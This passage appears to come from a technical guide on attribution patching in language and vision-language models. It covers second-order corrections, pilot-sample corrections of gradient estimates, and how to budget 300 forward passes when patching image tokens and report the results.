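The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it for Pythia-410M on the name task, where the change in activation was too large for a single step. Even five steps left large errors on factual questions. The paper's text gives reductions of 72 to 90% for attention heads with one step, but the 13 reductions in its main results range from 4 to 92%, and only one is above 62%.

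The reliability score is a fairly imprecise filter. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. Zhang and Wang also report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. That 28% appears to exclude the compute needed for the scores, which require the same second-derivative calculation as the one-step correction.

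Patching the doubtful components directly is usually a better use of compute than applying second-order corrections to their gradient estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two approaches on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On all three tasks, patching the components with the largest gradient estimates gave a lower error than applying second-order corrections to selected ones. Direct patching took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds per layer, while the one-step correction took about 19 seconds. In a separate timing test on attention heads, one second-derivative calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches.

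Guided-AP uses exact patches of some components to correct the gradient estimates for the rest. It first patches a small pilot sample, drawn equally from eight groups of components ordered by gradient estimate. It then adds the median error in this sample to all the unmeasured estimates and uses the remaining passes to patch the highest-ranked components.

This lowered the average error by 11 to 26% across three language models, compared with using the same time to measure only the highest-ranked components. The pilot took 64 of the 256 measurements, and a pilot of 16 did nearly as well. The pilot sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the correction from the highest-ranked components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

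Both ways of dividing the measurements found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly improves estimates for weaker components. These results come from neurons and attention heads in text-only models, so for image tokens the pilot would be useful mainly for showing how accurate the gradients are.

### Dividing 300 passes

Suppose a researcher has 300 forward passes for one pair of images, one layer and 4,096 image tokens. This is about 7% of the cost of a full sweep. A reasonable division is:

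| Passes | Use |
|---|---|
| 65 | Quadtree search by noising, including the clean run |
| 128 | Random subsets of the area left unsplit |
| 100 | Patching single tokens |
| 7 | Baselines and repeats |

The seven passes come first where possible. One is the counterfactual run, one patches the clean run with its own activations to test the code, and one patches the whole image. Two more patch the selected region and its complement after the search. The last two repeat earlier tests in a different batch to measure numerical noise. The gradient also needs one backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes and isn't included in the 300.

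If the search splits three regions in every round, it leaves 13 blocks of 16 by 16 tokens and nine blocks of each smaller size unsplit, and reaches only 12 single tokens. The random subsets target the other 4,084 tokens. Dividing these into blocks of 4 by 4 tokens, while keeping the nine 2 by 2 blocks whole, gives 262 groups. With an inclusion probability of 1/4, each group appears in about 32 of the 128 subsets.

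This is enough to rule out a strong missed group, but not a weak one. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the standard error for each group is about 0.06. Among 262 groups with no effect, the largest estimate will typically be about three standard errors from zero by chance. The test adds another 1.7 standard errors, so the bound will be around 0.29 logits even if the search has missed nothing. The bound applies to whole groups, so tokens with opposing effects within a 4 by 4 square can still cancel.

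Of the 100 single-token passes, 60 could test the tokens with the highest gradient estimates, and 24 could test a pilot sample of three tokens from each of eight ranks. The remaining 16 could test every token in the group with the largest estimate from the random subsets. If the pilot shows that the gradient estimates are poor, the 60 passes are better used on tokens in the regions the search selected.

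The results for the starting blocks may already show that the evidence is diffuse. Suppose patching the whole image changes the logit difference by −3.0, while each of the 16 blocks changes it by −0.1 to −0.3. Finding single tokens is then unlikely to explain much of the answer, and the researcher should stop the quadtree after its first 17 passes. The other 283 could be divided as follows:

- 64 passes to patch each block of 8 by 8 tokens separately
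- 192 passes to patch random combinations of those 64 blocks
- 20 passes for single tokens
- 7 passes for baselines and repeats

The 64 separate tests give a complete but coarse map. A regression on the 192 combinations estimates each block's effect a second time, and its prediction errors show whether the effects are close to additive.

If patching the whole image has a large effect but patching any single starting block has almost none, the budget needs a different change, because redundancy or cancellation is more likely than diffuse evidence. Moving 64 of the random-subset passes to a denoising search would test for redundancy. If the main search has found a region but the rest of the image seems to matter only when that region is gone, every random subset should include that region, so that backup copies can have an effect.

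### What to report

Another researcher needs the settings of the search to judge what it could have missed. For the 300-pass example, using a photograph of a car and a recoloured copy, the report might state:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Grouping | 16 blocks of 16 by 16 tokens, split into quarters, with at most three splits per round |
| Replacement value | Activations from the same photograph with the car recoloured |
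| Direction | Noising, at the input to the first language-model layer |
| Threshold | 0.25 logits, positive or negative |
| Passes used | 300, including 65 for the search |
| Area left unsplit | 4,084 of 4,096 tokens, including 3,328 in full-size starting blocks |

Reports should separate the unsplit area into regions with effects below the threshold and regions that passed the threshold but could not be split further because of the limit of three splits. Any additional passes should go to the second group first, because the search has already found an effect there.
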